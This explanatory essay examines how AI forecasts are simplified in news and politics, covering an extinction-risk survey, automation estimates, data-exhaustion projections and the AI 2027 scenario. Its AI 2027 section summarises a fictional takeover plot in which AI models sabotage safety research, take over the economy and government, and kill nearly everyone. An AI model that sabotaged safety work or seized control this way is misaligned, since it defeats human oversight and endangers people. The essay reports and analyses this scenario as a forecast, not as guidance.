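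Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. Scientific American's headline presents the exaggeration as fact, while the line below it says only that the survey "may have been biased".

In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responded to the main criticisms in *FAQ*. Her best evidence is about who took part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only 10.3% reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought about those impacts only a little or very little, the median risk estimate was still 5%. This is good evidence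 that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the headline figure.

If people who have barely thought about a question give the same median answer as everyone else, the survey is more convincing as a record of opinion than as a forecast. The 5% median may partly reflect what educated people say to express a small but serious chance. Grace doubts that respondents meant something far smaller, since a person who believed in a one-in-a-million chance could have entered 0% or 1%. But Ezra Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of other unlikely events. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed this effect only once, and that the lower answers may not be more reliable.

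Her evidence about people who didn't respond is weaker, though she compared their demographics. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people the survey contacted. People who had studied in Asia also took part less often, and they gave higher estimates of risk. These differences are too small to explain the result. Differences in opinion within each group could matter more, and they wouldn't show up in a demographic comparison.

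Dietterich objects to the questions, which Grace's analysis of participation doesn't address. She notes, however, that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. She also says that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so researchers have little incentive to please any one funder. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that justify closer study.

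### A different question and the opposite headline

In summer 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers. They asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand. One of them wrote about the results for Responsible AI UK in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose full headline ends "Our survey suggests not".

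The two surveys conflict less than their headlines do. People answering an open question name the worry that comes to mind first, and someone can name misinformation while still giving extinction a 5% chance. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace considers the London survey less reliable because its response rate was only 4%, but that would not explain why the two headlines conflict. A reader who saw only one of the headlines would misunderstand what researchers think.

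The AI Impacts data are now three years old. In October 2025, Grace wrote that the results of a fourth survey, from 2024, were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by mid-April 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress.

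Opinion may well have shifted, but whether to slow frontier development is a different question from what overall pace of progress is best. Sandle also describes the unease as no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners, but every AI Impacts survey since 2016 has found a median extinction risk of at least 5%, so it wasn't confined to them before.

### The 47% of American jobs

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. They first had a group of machine-learning researchers judge whether machines could do all the work in each of 70 occupations. An algorithm then learned how those judgments related to nine features of the work, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. It used this to give each of 702 occupations a probability, p, of being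 automatable. Frey and Osborne counted the workers in every occupation above a cutoff:

share at high risk = workers in occupations with p > 0.7 / all workers

The 47% figure counts all workers in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7, and none in occupations below that cutoff. It describes how closely the jobs that existed at the time resembled work that a small group of specialists thought machines could do, and does not predict unemployment. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and suggested a timescale of "perhaps a decade or two".

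Some retellings changed what the 47% figure measured. In *The onrushing wave* (2014), *The Economist* reported that jobs were at high risk in 47% of occupational categories. The figure is a share of workers, and the two shares differ because some occupations employ millions of people and others a few thousand. In 2015, the BBC published an online tool that let readers enter their job title and see how likely that job was to be automated within two decades. The tool made a loose timescale look like a deadline and applied an occupation's average to each reader's own job.

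In 2016 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a much lower estimate in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn. They argued that people with the same job title often do different work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% chance of being automatable, but only 24% of those clerks could do their jobs without either group work or face-to-face contact. Arntz and colleagues used a survey of individual workers' tasks to estimate how tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then calculated a new probability for each worker. On average across 21 countries, 9% of workers were above the 70% cutoff, the same share as in the United States.

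In a 2017 follow-up paper, they tested how much of the difference came from the method. Using the same American data, they estimated 38% when they treated everyone in an occupation as alike and 9% when they allowed for differences between workers. So variation within occupations explains most of the gap. The 9% figure could still be wrong, because the method relies on the original judgments about 70 occupations and on workers' descriptions of their own tasks.

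A White House report of December 2016 gave both figures, saying that estimates of the share of threatened jobs ranged from 9% to 47%. Giving both is better than choosing one, but the range can look like an uncertainty interval when the two figures actually come from different methods. Two years later, another OECD study, by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, put 14% of jobs above the 70% cutoff and a further 32% between 50% and 70%. *The Economist* added the two groups together for its headline, "A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation". A reader who remembered the 47% would probably have taken this as confirmation, although the new figure on the original definition was 14%, less than a third as high.

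### When training text runs out

Epoch AI has revised its projection of when training text will run out more than once, and reporters have had to update their coverage. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues compared the growth of training datasets with the amount of text available and projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, "likely before 2026". Lower-quality text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

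News coverage kept the year 2026 but dropped the word "before". *MIT Technology Review* reported that the data might run out "as early as 2026", while *New Scientist* used the headline "AI chatbots could hit a ceiling after 2026 as training data runs out". *The Conversation* warned in a 2023 headline that "we could run out of data to train AI by 2026". "Before" makes 2026 the latest date, "as early as" makes it the earliest, and "after" makes it a turning point. The distinction between high- and low-quality text also matters, because the later dates projected for low-quality text make the problem look much less urgent.

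Epoch's 2024 version gave later dates. By then, researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as the sources the first version had classed as high quality, and that developers could train on the same text several times with little loss in performance. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they trained models on more data than is optimal for a given amount of compute.

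The range of dates is fairly narrow because datasets grow fast. A tenfold error in the estimated stock changes the date by only 3.3 years if datasets double each year, and by 2.1 years if they triple. An unexpected change in the trend would matter more. That happened between the two versions of the projection, when better methods changed which text counted as useful.

The Associated Press kept Epoch's full range, 2026 to 2032, in its June 2024 report and noted that the same researchers had earlier projected a cutoff in 2026. Its reporter had interviewed the forecasters, which may explain the care. In December 2024, *Nature* reported a single year, 2028, which is near the middle of Epoch's range. This is a reasonable summary, but readers can't tell from it how wide the range was.

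### What analyses of AI news have found

Researchers use content analysis to learn what AI coverage is usually like, because individual cases can't show this. They collect a large sample of articles and record features such as topics, sources and tone.

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 articles from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Coverage like this would favor company forecasts over those from academics or nonprofits. Tech Brew (2025) quoted a similar complaint from the London survey team, that researchers' varied opinions are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" in the public debate.

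The balance between benefits and risks in news coverage of AI seems to have changed over time. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, analyzed 30 years of *New York Times* articles and found that coverage had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though worries about losing control were growing. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), by Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues, also found that articles discussed benefits more often than risks, but were more specific about the risks. Headlines were darker after the release of ChatGPT. In *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins examined 671 British headlines from early 2023 and found that impending danger was a prominent theme.

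The 5% headlines were prominent, but extinction is a small part of news coverage of AI risks. In *Global perspectives of AI risks and harms* (2025), Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos studied news from 27 countries. Societal risks appeared most often, followed by legal and rights-related risks, harmful content, and effects on people's thinking. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones.

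Most of these samples consist of text from large newspapers, often in English, and several predate the current public interest in AI. They largely miss television, podcasts, newsletters and short videos, where many people now get their news. The studies also measure what articles are about, not whether they are accurate. A researcher could classify an article on the AI Impacts survey as "existential risk, negative tone" without noticing that it had dropped the words "or more".

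### Where exaggeration begins

Health researchers have done the comparison that these studies lack. Petroc Sumner and colleagues published *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* in the *BMJ* in 2014. They collected 462 press releases from 20 British universities, the scientific papers behind them, and 668 news stories on the same research. They checked each release and story for three kinds of exaggeration, where its claims went further than the paper's.

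| Exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the release did | News stories containing it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims that one thing causes another | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was already in the universities' press releases. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and reporters may have independently exaggerated the same findings. The study also judged releases and news stories against the journal papers, so it couldn't detect exaggeration in the papers themselves. Exaggerated releases were not clearly more likely to get news coverage, which suggests that universities would have lost little coverage by being careful.

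Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of AI forecasts. Many forecasts have no press release, but a blog post or thread on X often serves the same purpose. A researcher could collect these announcements with the original papers and the resulting news stories, then check each for the forecast's quantity, date, condition and uncertainty range.

The few cases that are easy to compare don't all fit the pattern in health news. METR's blog post on the time-horizon graph left out qualifications in the paper. Frey and Osborne's abstract describes 47% of employment as "at risk", without the word "high" or the timescale. But AI Impacts drew attention to the conflicting answers in its survey, and most of the distortion came later. All three forecasts are famous, perhaps partly because of how they were reported, so they can't show where errors usually begin.

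### Summaries written by machines

A growing number of people get news from text such as chatbot answers, search summaries and automated news digests, which language models write from other sources. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of news audiences in 48 countries, 7% of respondents, and 15% of those under 25, used AI chatbots for news each week.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the evidence supported. A typical change is from "the treatment was effective in these patients" to "the treatment is effective". The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as summaries by human experts to contain such generalizations, and asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made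 the problem worse. The same kind of change would turn "the median respondent gave a 5% chance" into "AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction", as human headline writers have already done.

In a larger 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so the error rates may be lower now. Neither looked at AI forecasts in particular.

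Automated summaries also change how errors spread. A reporter who is unsure what a survey question meant can call its author, but an automated digest is usually based only on the text the system retrieves, which may be another outlet's mistaken version. If other systems then use that digest as a source, the mistake can appear on many sites and look well supported. But a reader who doubts a chatbot's summary can ask for the original wording, uncertainty range or sample size, and get an answer within seconds if the model has access to the paper.

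## AI 2027 and its readers in politics

AI 2027 is a story about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published it in April 2025, and the US vice president said in May that he had read it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI over safety concerns. In his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, he had anticipated the rise of chatbots, $100 million training runs and American export controls on AI chips. He worked full-time on AI 2027 with Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, and Romeo Dean contributed part-time. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the project, Lifland said the team began work more than a year before publication and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

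Lifland gave several reasons for telling a story. People who warned of an AI takeover seldom worked out the steps leading to one, and a concrete version gives critics something to disagree with. He also thought more people would finish a story than an abstract argument, and that it would feel more real to them.

### The plot

AI 2027 begins in mid-2025 with AI models that are getting better at writing code. By early 2026 they have made AI software progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. In early 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has nearly automated coding. China steals the files needed to run OpenBrain's best model, and the company's lead shrinks to a few months. OpenBrain's models then do more and more of the work of building their successors, and the company reaches superintelligence within about a year.

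By then the models have goals that conflict with people's. OpenBrain's staff find signs that a model is sabotaging safety research, and an employee leaks the evidence to *The New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going. The models come to run the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer way of building AI, which happens to work. The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They added the slowdown ending to show what success would require, and because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were.

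The AI 2027 team tried to write an ending in which people had enough time to be confident that the AI was safe, but they couldn't make the politics believable. Even the story's good outcome therefore depends on luck. This result is informative, but readers of the finished story can't see the failed drafts.

### What the authors meant by 2027

Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms top experts at cognitive work, was 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The team still regarded 2027 as at or near the single most likely year, but thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive later.

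A forecast's most likely date (the mode) can come well before its median date because possible delays add up. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a blog post from a few weeks after the launch, gives the example of a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest. A story that follows the most likely course leaves out all three, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

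Choosing the most likely event at every step also makes a story too uneventful. Lifland gave the example of something extraordinary having a 3% chance of happening each month. Over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%, but a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month would include none. The authors tried to get the main developments right and filled in details they considered improbable. Lifland recalled putting the probability of the AI adopting the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20%.

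The AI 2027 team's bets also show their uncertainty. They accepted an even $100 bet that AI would become a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. In another bet, they win $800 if AI 2027 proves as accurate by April 2028 as Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, and lose $100 if it doesn't. The second bet is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 11%, yet their blog post joked that they were giving the money away.

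### The forecasts beneath the story

The website backs the story with supplements on computing power, timelines, "takeoff" (how fast AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence), AI goals and security. A panel beside the text shows some of the numbers changing as the reader scrolls. The team prepared the compute forecast early and built it into the plot. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines and takeoff supplements came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning, although the presentation suggests that the team calculated the dates before writing the story. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken too much rewriting.

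The most technical objection to the timelines supplement came from Peter Johnson, a reader who posted on Reddit and LessWrong. One version of the forecast extends METR's time-horizon trend and assumes that each doubling may take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction r, then all the doublings together take:

total time = T / r

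If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months. This result doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so Johnson complained that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The authors conceded that their implementation of the trend was "quick-and-dirty" and that they should have made its influence clearer. They replied that nobody would have reason to expect such a trend for a sloth, and that they had relied more on a separate forecast, which estimates the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work.

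Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, questioned the takeoff forecast, which compresses about a hundred years of research at human speed into roughly one year. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If 5% of those hundred years of research could not be sped up, the work would still take at least five years, however fast AI did the rest.

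The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied, with the authors' endorsement, that once AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, no part of the work remains that only people can do. He thought computing power for experiments was the more serious limit, and that better judgment about which experiments to run might overcome much of it. Nobody has measured how far judgment can replace computing power at that level, so the disagreement is hard to settle. Few political readers are likely to have followed it, but it concerns the speed of the takeoff, which leaves the committee in the story so little time to decide.

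### The launch

The AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks and that 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Epoch AI counted 229,000 users on its site in 2024, though the two groups may count visitors differently.

The authors appeared on *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* technology podcast, on conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and on a podcast from Lawfare, which covers law and national security. They also gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. *Powerful Predictions*, an essay on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, also credits Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, and the site's visual design for AI 2027's reach. A YouTube retelling later drew millions of views.

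Intermediaries simplified the forecast almost immediately. In May 2025, Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his *New York Times* podcast, Interesting Times, and introduced the forecast by saying that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us". Douthat kept the uncertainty with "may" and mentioned both a utopian and a fatal outcome, but the only year he gave was 2027, although Kokotajlo's median estimate was already later.

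### Vance and other political readers

Vice President JD Vance spoke to Douthat later that month. He said he was worried about AI and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", though he had not listened to the podcast. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might then be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

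His answer is good evidence that AI 2027 reached him, but it doesn't show how closely he read it. He did not endorse its dates, call loss of control likely or promise any policy, but he did not rule out a pause either. His reason for doubt closely resembles the dilemma of the committee in the story, which has to choose between slowing down and staying ahead of China. The vice president is also a character in AI 2027, which may have made it more interesting to him than most technical reports.

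Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town referred in the British parliament on 22 January to "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of its debates. He used the scenario's name as shorthand for a kind of risk, without repeating any of its claims, and asked how the government was preparing and working with other countries. The minister described the work of the UK's AI Security Institute and an international network for testing AI, but did not discuss the scenario (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

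A week later the Lords debated whether Britain should propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Hansard, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the debate by citing warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the AI Security Institute, and thanked ControlAI, a campaign group, for its support. Lord Strasburger cited a 2022 survey in which, he said, most AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That roughly matches the answers to AI Impacts' question about humans losing control of AI, but the median answer to its more general question was 5%. A politician with four minutes to speak can probably use a well-known name or a percentage more easily than a long story.

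The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, also used AI 2027. In April 2025 its *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* presented the scenario as a reason for the United States to conduct national security audits of advanced AI models. The center had already recommended those audits to the Trump administration, so AI 2027 gave it a new argument for an existing proposal. That is weaker evidence of influence than a change of position would be.

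### A warning or a reason to race

Some critics think political readers took AI 2027 mainly as a story about beating China. Rivalry drives much of the plot, and in the one ending where people survive, American AI is safe and Chinese AI is not. They think Vance's worry about pausing alone shows that the safety message failed. But AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is not a recommendation disguised as a prediction, and that its authors hope the events never happen. The people of both countries also die in the race ending.

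Defenders add that Washington was treating technology as a contest with China long before AI 2027. Given that history, it is notable that a vice president discussed a pause at all. His answer can't settle the disagreement because nobody recorded his views before he read the scenario. He may have kept an opinion he already held, or the scenario may have led him to think more about a pause.

He may also have come across the race argument elsewhere. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays that forecast AGI around 2027 and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. In AI 2027, the race leads to disaster. But both works forecast AGI at about the same date, with China close behind, so someone who remembered only those two points could confuse them.

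Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, describe how a warning could lose its purpose when people shorten it. Their example is "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation of the AI industry". Reduced to "Superintelligence is coming", it can excite investors and entrepreneurs who want to build it first. As a precedent, they cite a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start the company.

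The researchers offer this as a plausible mechanism and say they did not measure its effect on AI development. They interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analyzed news articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024. All of this material predates AI 2027, and none of the interviewees were politicians. Experiments on the public can show whether shorter timelines change opinions, but not what a particular official or investor did after reading a forecast.

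Gary Marcus, who also criticized METR's graph, called works like *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for AI companies, since a belief that AGI is imminent helps them raise money. The AI Futures Project had anticipated the accusation, writing in the introduction to *AI 2027*, "We have no desire to hype AI ourselves". That statement addresses motives, but even a sincere warning could help a company raise money.

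### The later dates and the complaints about them

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be "going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* names Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, among the people who noticed, and says he was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". The phrase is Marcus's, and Marcus had opposed the scenario from the start, so it may overstate Krishnan's complaint. Still, it suggests that Krishnan had understood 2027 as a promise. Krishnan left the White House at the end of June 2026, The Next Web reported.

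Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, though a median of around 2030 implies closer to an even chance. He claims more broadly that the United States had built its "entire national policy" around imminent AGI, and that the White House took its cues from podcasts that welcomed AI 2027 and refused to air his rebuttal. He sees similar talking points in Washington but names no decision that anyone made because of the scenario.

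More confusion followed after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December 2025. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists errors in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*. Several articles implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old modal year with a result from the new model that was not a modal year, or treated the website's default forecast as Kokotajlo's when it used Lifland's assumptions. *Inc*'s headline said that an expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", but even in the scenario's race ending, humanity survives until 2030.

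The table gives each author's median date for AGI. The earliest entry for Lifland refers to "transformative AI", a related milestone.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, first draft of AI 2027 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
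| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Corrections to the group's own timelines model caused part of Lifland's revision. These are large changes for nine months, though smaller than the eight years suggested by comparing the 2027 in the title with Lifland's 2035. Because both medians moved by more than the time that had passed, readers had reason to feel that AGI was getting further away.

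The AI 2027 team accepts some of the blame. It admits that it did not prominently display its old medians or its new modal year, and it has since added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. But readers were always likely to remember the title, which contains a date that neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland considered an even bet by the time they published.

The dates have since moved earlier. The AI Futures Project subtitled its April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the authors' timelines have become slightly shorter again. The group now plans regular updates. Frequent revision is good practice in forecasting, but an official who has already complained about one change may see it as a sign of unreliability.

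### Do good predictions change policy?

A month after AI 2027 appeared, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Powerless Predictions* that such work had achieved surprisingly little. He accepts that forecasters had been right about the general direction of AI, but complains that hardly anyone turns their predictions into political strategy, so advocates campaign on current conditions and lose when those change.

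Leicht's examples come from 2023 and 2024. Advocates did not foresee that growing commercial interest in AI would weaken the international safety summits, or that their ties to one party would help end President Biden's executive order. They also relied on compute thresholds that were becoming less precise, which he thinks contributed to the governor's veto of SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill. Better forecasting might not have changed these outcomes. An advocate who predicted Trump's return to office could have built more Republican support, but Trump might still have revoked the order.

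Leicht thinks AI policy changes mostly during brief windows, such as after a first major misuse or visible job losses, when politicians have few fixed positions and suddenly need ideas. He therefore wants each organization to bet on one course of events. A group that expects job losses to come first should build ties with unions years in advance, because it will lack credibility if it shows up only once the subject is popular. He accepts that a group that bets wrongly could become obsolete, and relies on different groups making different bets. The reaction to AI 2027's revised dates shows how much even appearing to make such a bet can hurt a group.

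His statement that advocates had recently failed to win much is out of date, since California and New York passed frontier AI laws later in 2025. His narrower point about ignoring predictions has held up better, because California kept a fixed compute threshold and some of the most capable models of 2026 apparently fell below it.

In reply, *Powerful Predictions* surveys where people already use forecasts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had long worked on technical AI safety, turned to governance and public communication in 2023 because it thought AI would arrive before its research succeeded. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, predicts the results of its grants and later checks those predictions. Anthropic's safety policy calls for informal forecasts of how much a model might improve between rounds of testing.

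The essay's search found only three government policy documents that explicitly cite Epoch AI, from the UK, the European Commission and the Netherlands. That is an undercount, since the International Energy Agency and a Federal Reserve staff note also used Epoch's data. But the clearest cases of a forecast changing a decision still involve organizations that were already close to the field, whose staff know the forecasters, understand the caveats and can change plans without needing to win a vote.

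The AI Futures Project has since moved toward the strategic work that Leicht found missing. It runs a tabletop exercise in which people who work on AI policy play through a scenario. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed the transparency the plan would require of the United States and China, meant to keep them from racing. *Plan A* states what the project wants governments to do, which officials previously had to infer from a story about failure.

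## Experiments on how the public responds to AI forecasts

Experiments can show whether a forecast changes what people believe, because researchers randomly assign who sees which message. But most experiments on AI use general messages about its benefits or dangers, and few vary the forecast itself.

### Changing the year in a forecast

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date makes an AI forecast more alarming. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text saying that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace people in many jobs, including nurses, teachers, legal clerks and software engineers. The text gave the year as 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group saw no timeline.

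Participants then estimated when machines would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated how much they worried about losing work. They also said whether they supported policies such as limits on automation, job retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Zhang had already helped produce AI forecasts as a co-author of the 2018 survey paper by Katja Grace and colleagues.

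According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, these participants were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people who read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner, but that shorter timelines made no meaningful difference to when they thought jobs would be lost.

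The size of the groups limits what the experiment could detect. If they were equal, each had about 610 people. A difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance between one person's answer and the average), then has to reach about 0.11 to count as statistically significant:

1.96 × √(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.11

Combining the three forecast groups gives 1,830 people to compare with the control group, which lowers the smallest detectable difference to about 0.09. That may be why the rise in concern was clearer in the combined comparison. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a large effect of the forecast year, but it could have missed a small one.

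Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 date may have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. A spring 2026 survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, fits that explanation. Respondents forecast when an AI model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The public's near-term forecast was closer to the experts', with a median of three hours for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, compared with 3.4 hours among experts.

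Dates may matter more for other outcomes. Choi (2023) found that people who read about AI's effects as near saw greater risks in AI, but no greater benefits, than people who read about them as distant. This can be consistent with the result on job worries, since seeing a risk is different from worrying about losing a job.

### Conflicting accounts of Menon and Zhang's result

UC Merced, where Menon works, published an article that contradicts itself about the experiment's results. Near the top, it says shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs. Further down, it says that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, and that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates.

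According to the abstract, shorter timelines generally did not increase concern. The article's first statement probably describes the effect of reading *any* forecast, which did raise concern, as the effect of reading a *nearer* one. The statement about 2060 is consistent with the abstract if it refers to separate comparisons between each forecast group and the control group.

ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* then reported that the 2060 timeline "actually generated more worry" than the 2026 one, which doesn't follow from the 2060 result. For illustration, if the 2060 text raised worry by 0.12 standard deviations and the 2026 text by 0.08, only the first effect would be statistically significant with 610 people per group. But the 0.04 difference between them could easily be chance. Showing that one date worried people more than the other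 requires a direct comparison of the two groups, and the abstract reports no general effect of that kind.

The university's headline, "People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI", is wrong in a different way. Menon and Zhang measured whether a forecast changed people's worry, and found that it did across the three groups. Both retellings kept the sample size, the three dates and the finding that policy views hardly changed. As with the health research press releases, the errors began in the institution's publicity, and the next writer built on them.

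### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics of AI forecasting argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were split evenly between Americans and Britons.

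Participants in the treatment groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. Depending on the group, all five were about existential threats, present harms or benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the news would differ between groups in subject but not in tone. The control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

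The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some will look significant by chance.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
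|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 scale | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| The same, 1–10 scale | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1–5 scale | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| The same, 1–10 scale | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1–10 scale | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of present harms, 1–10 scale | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

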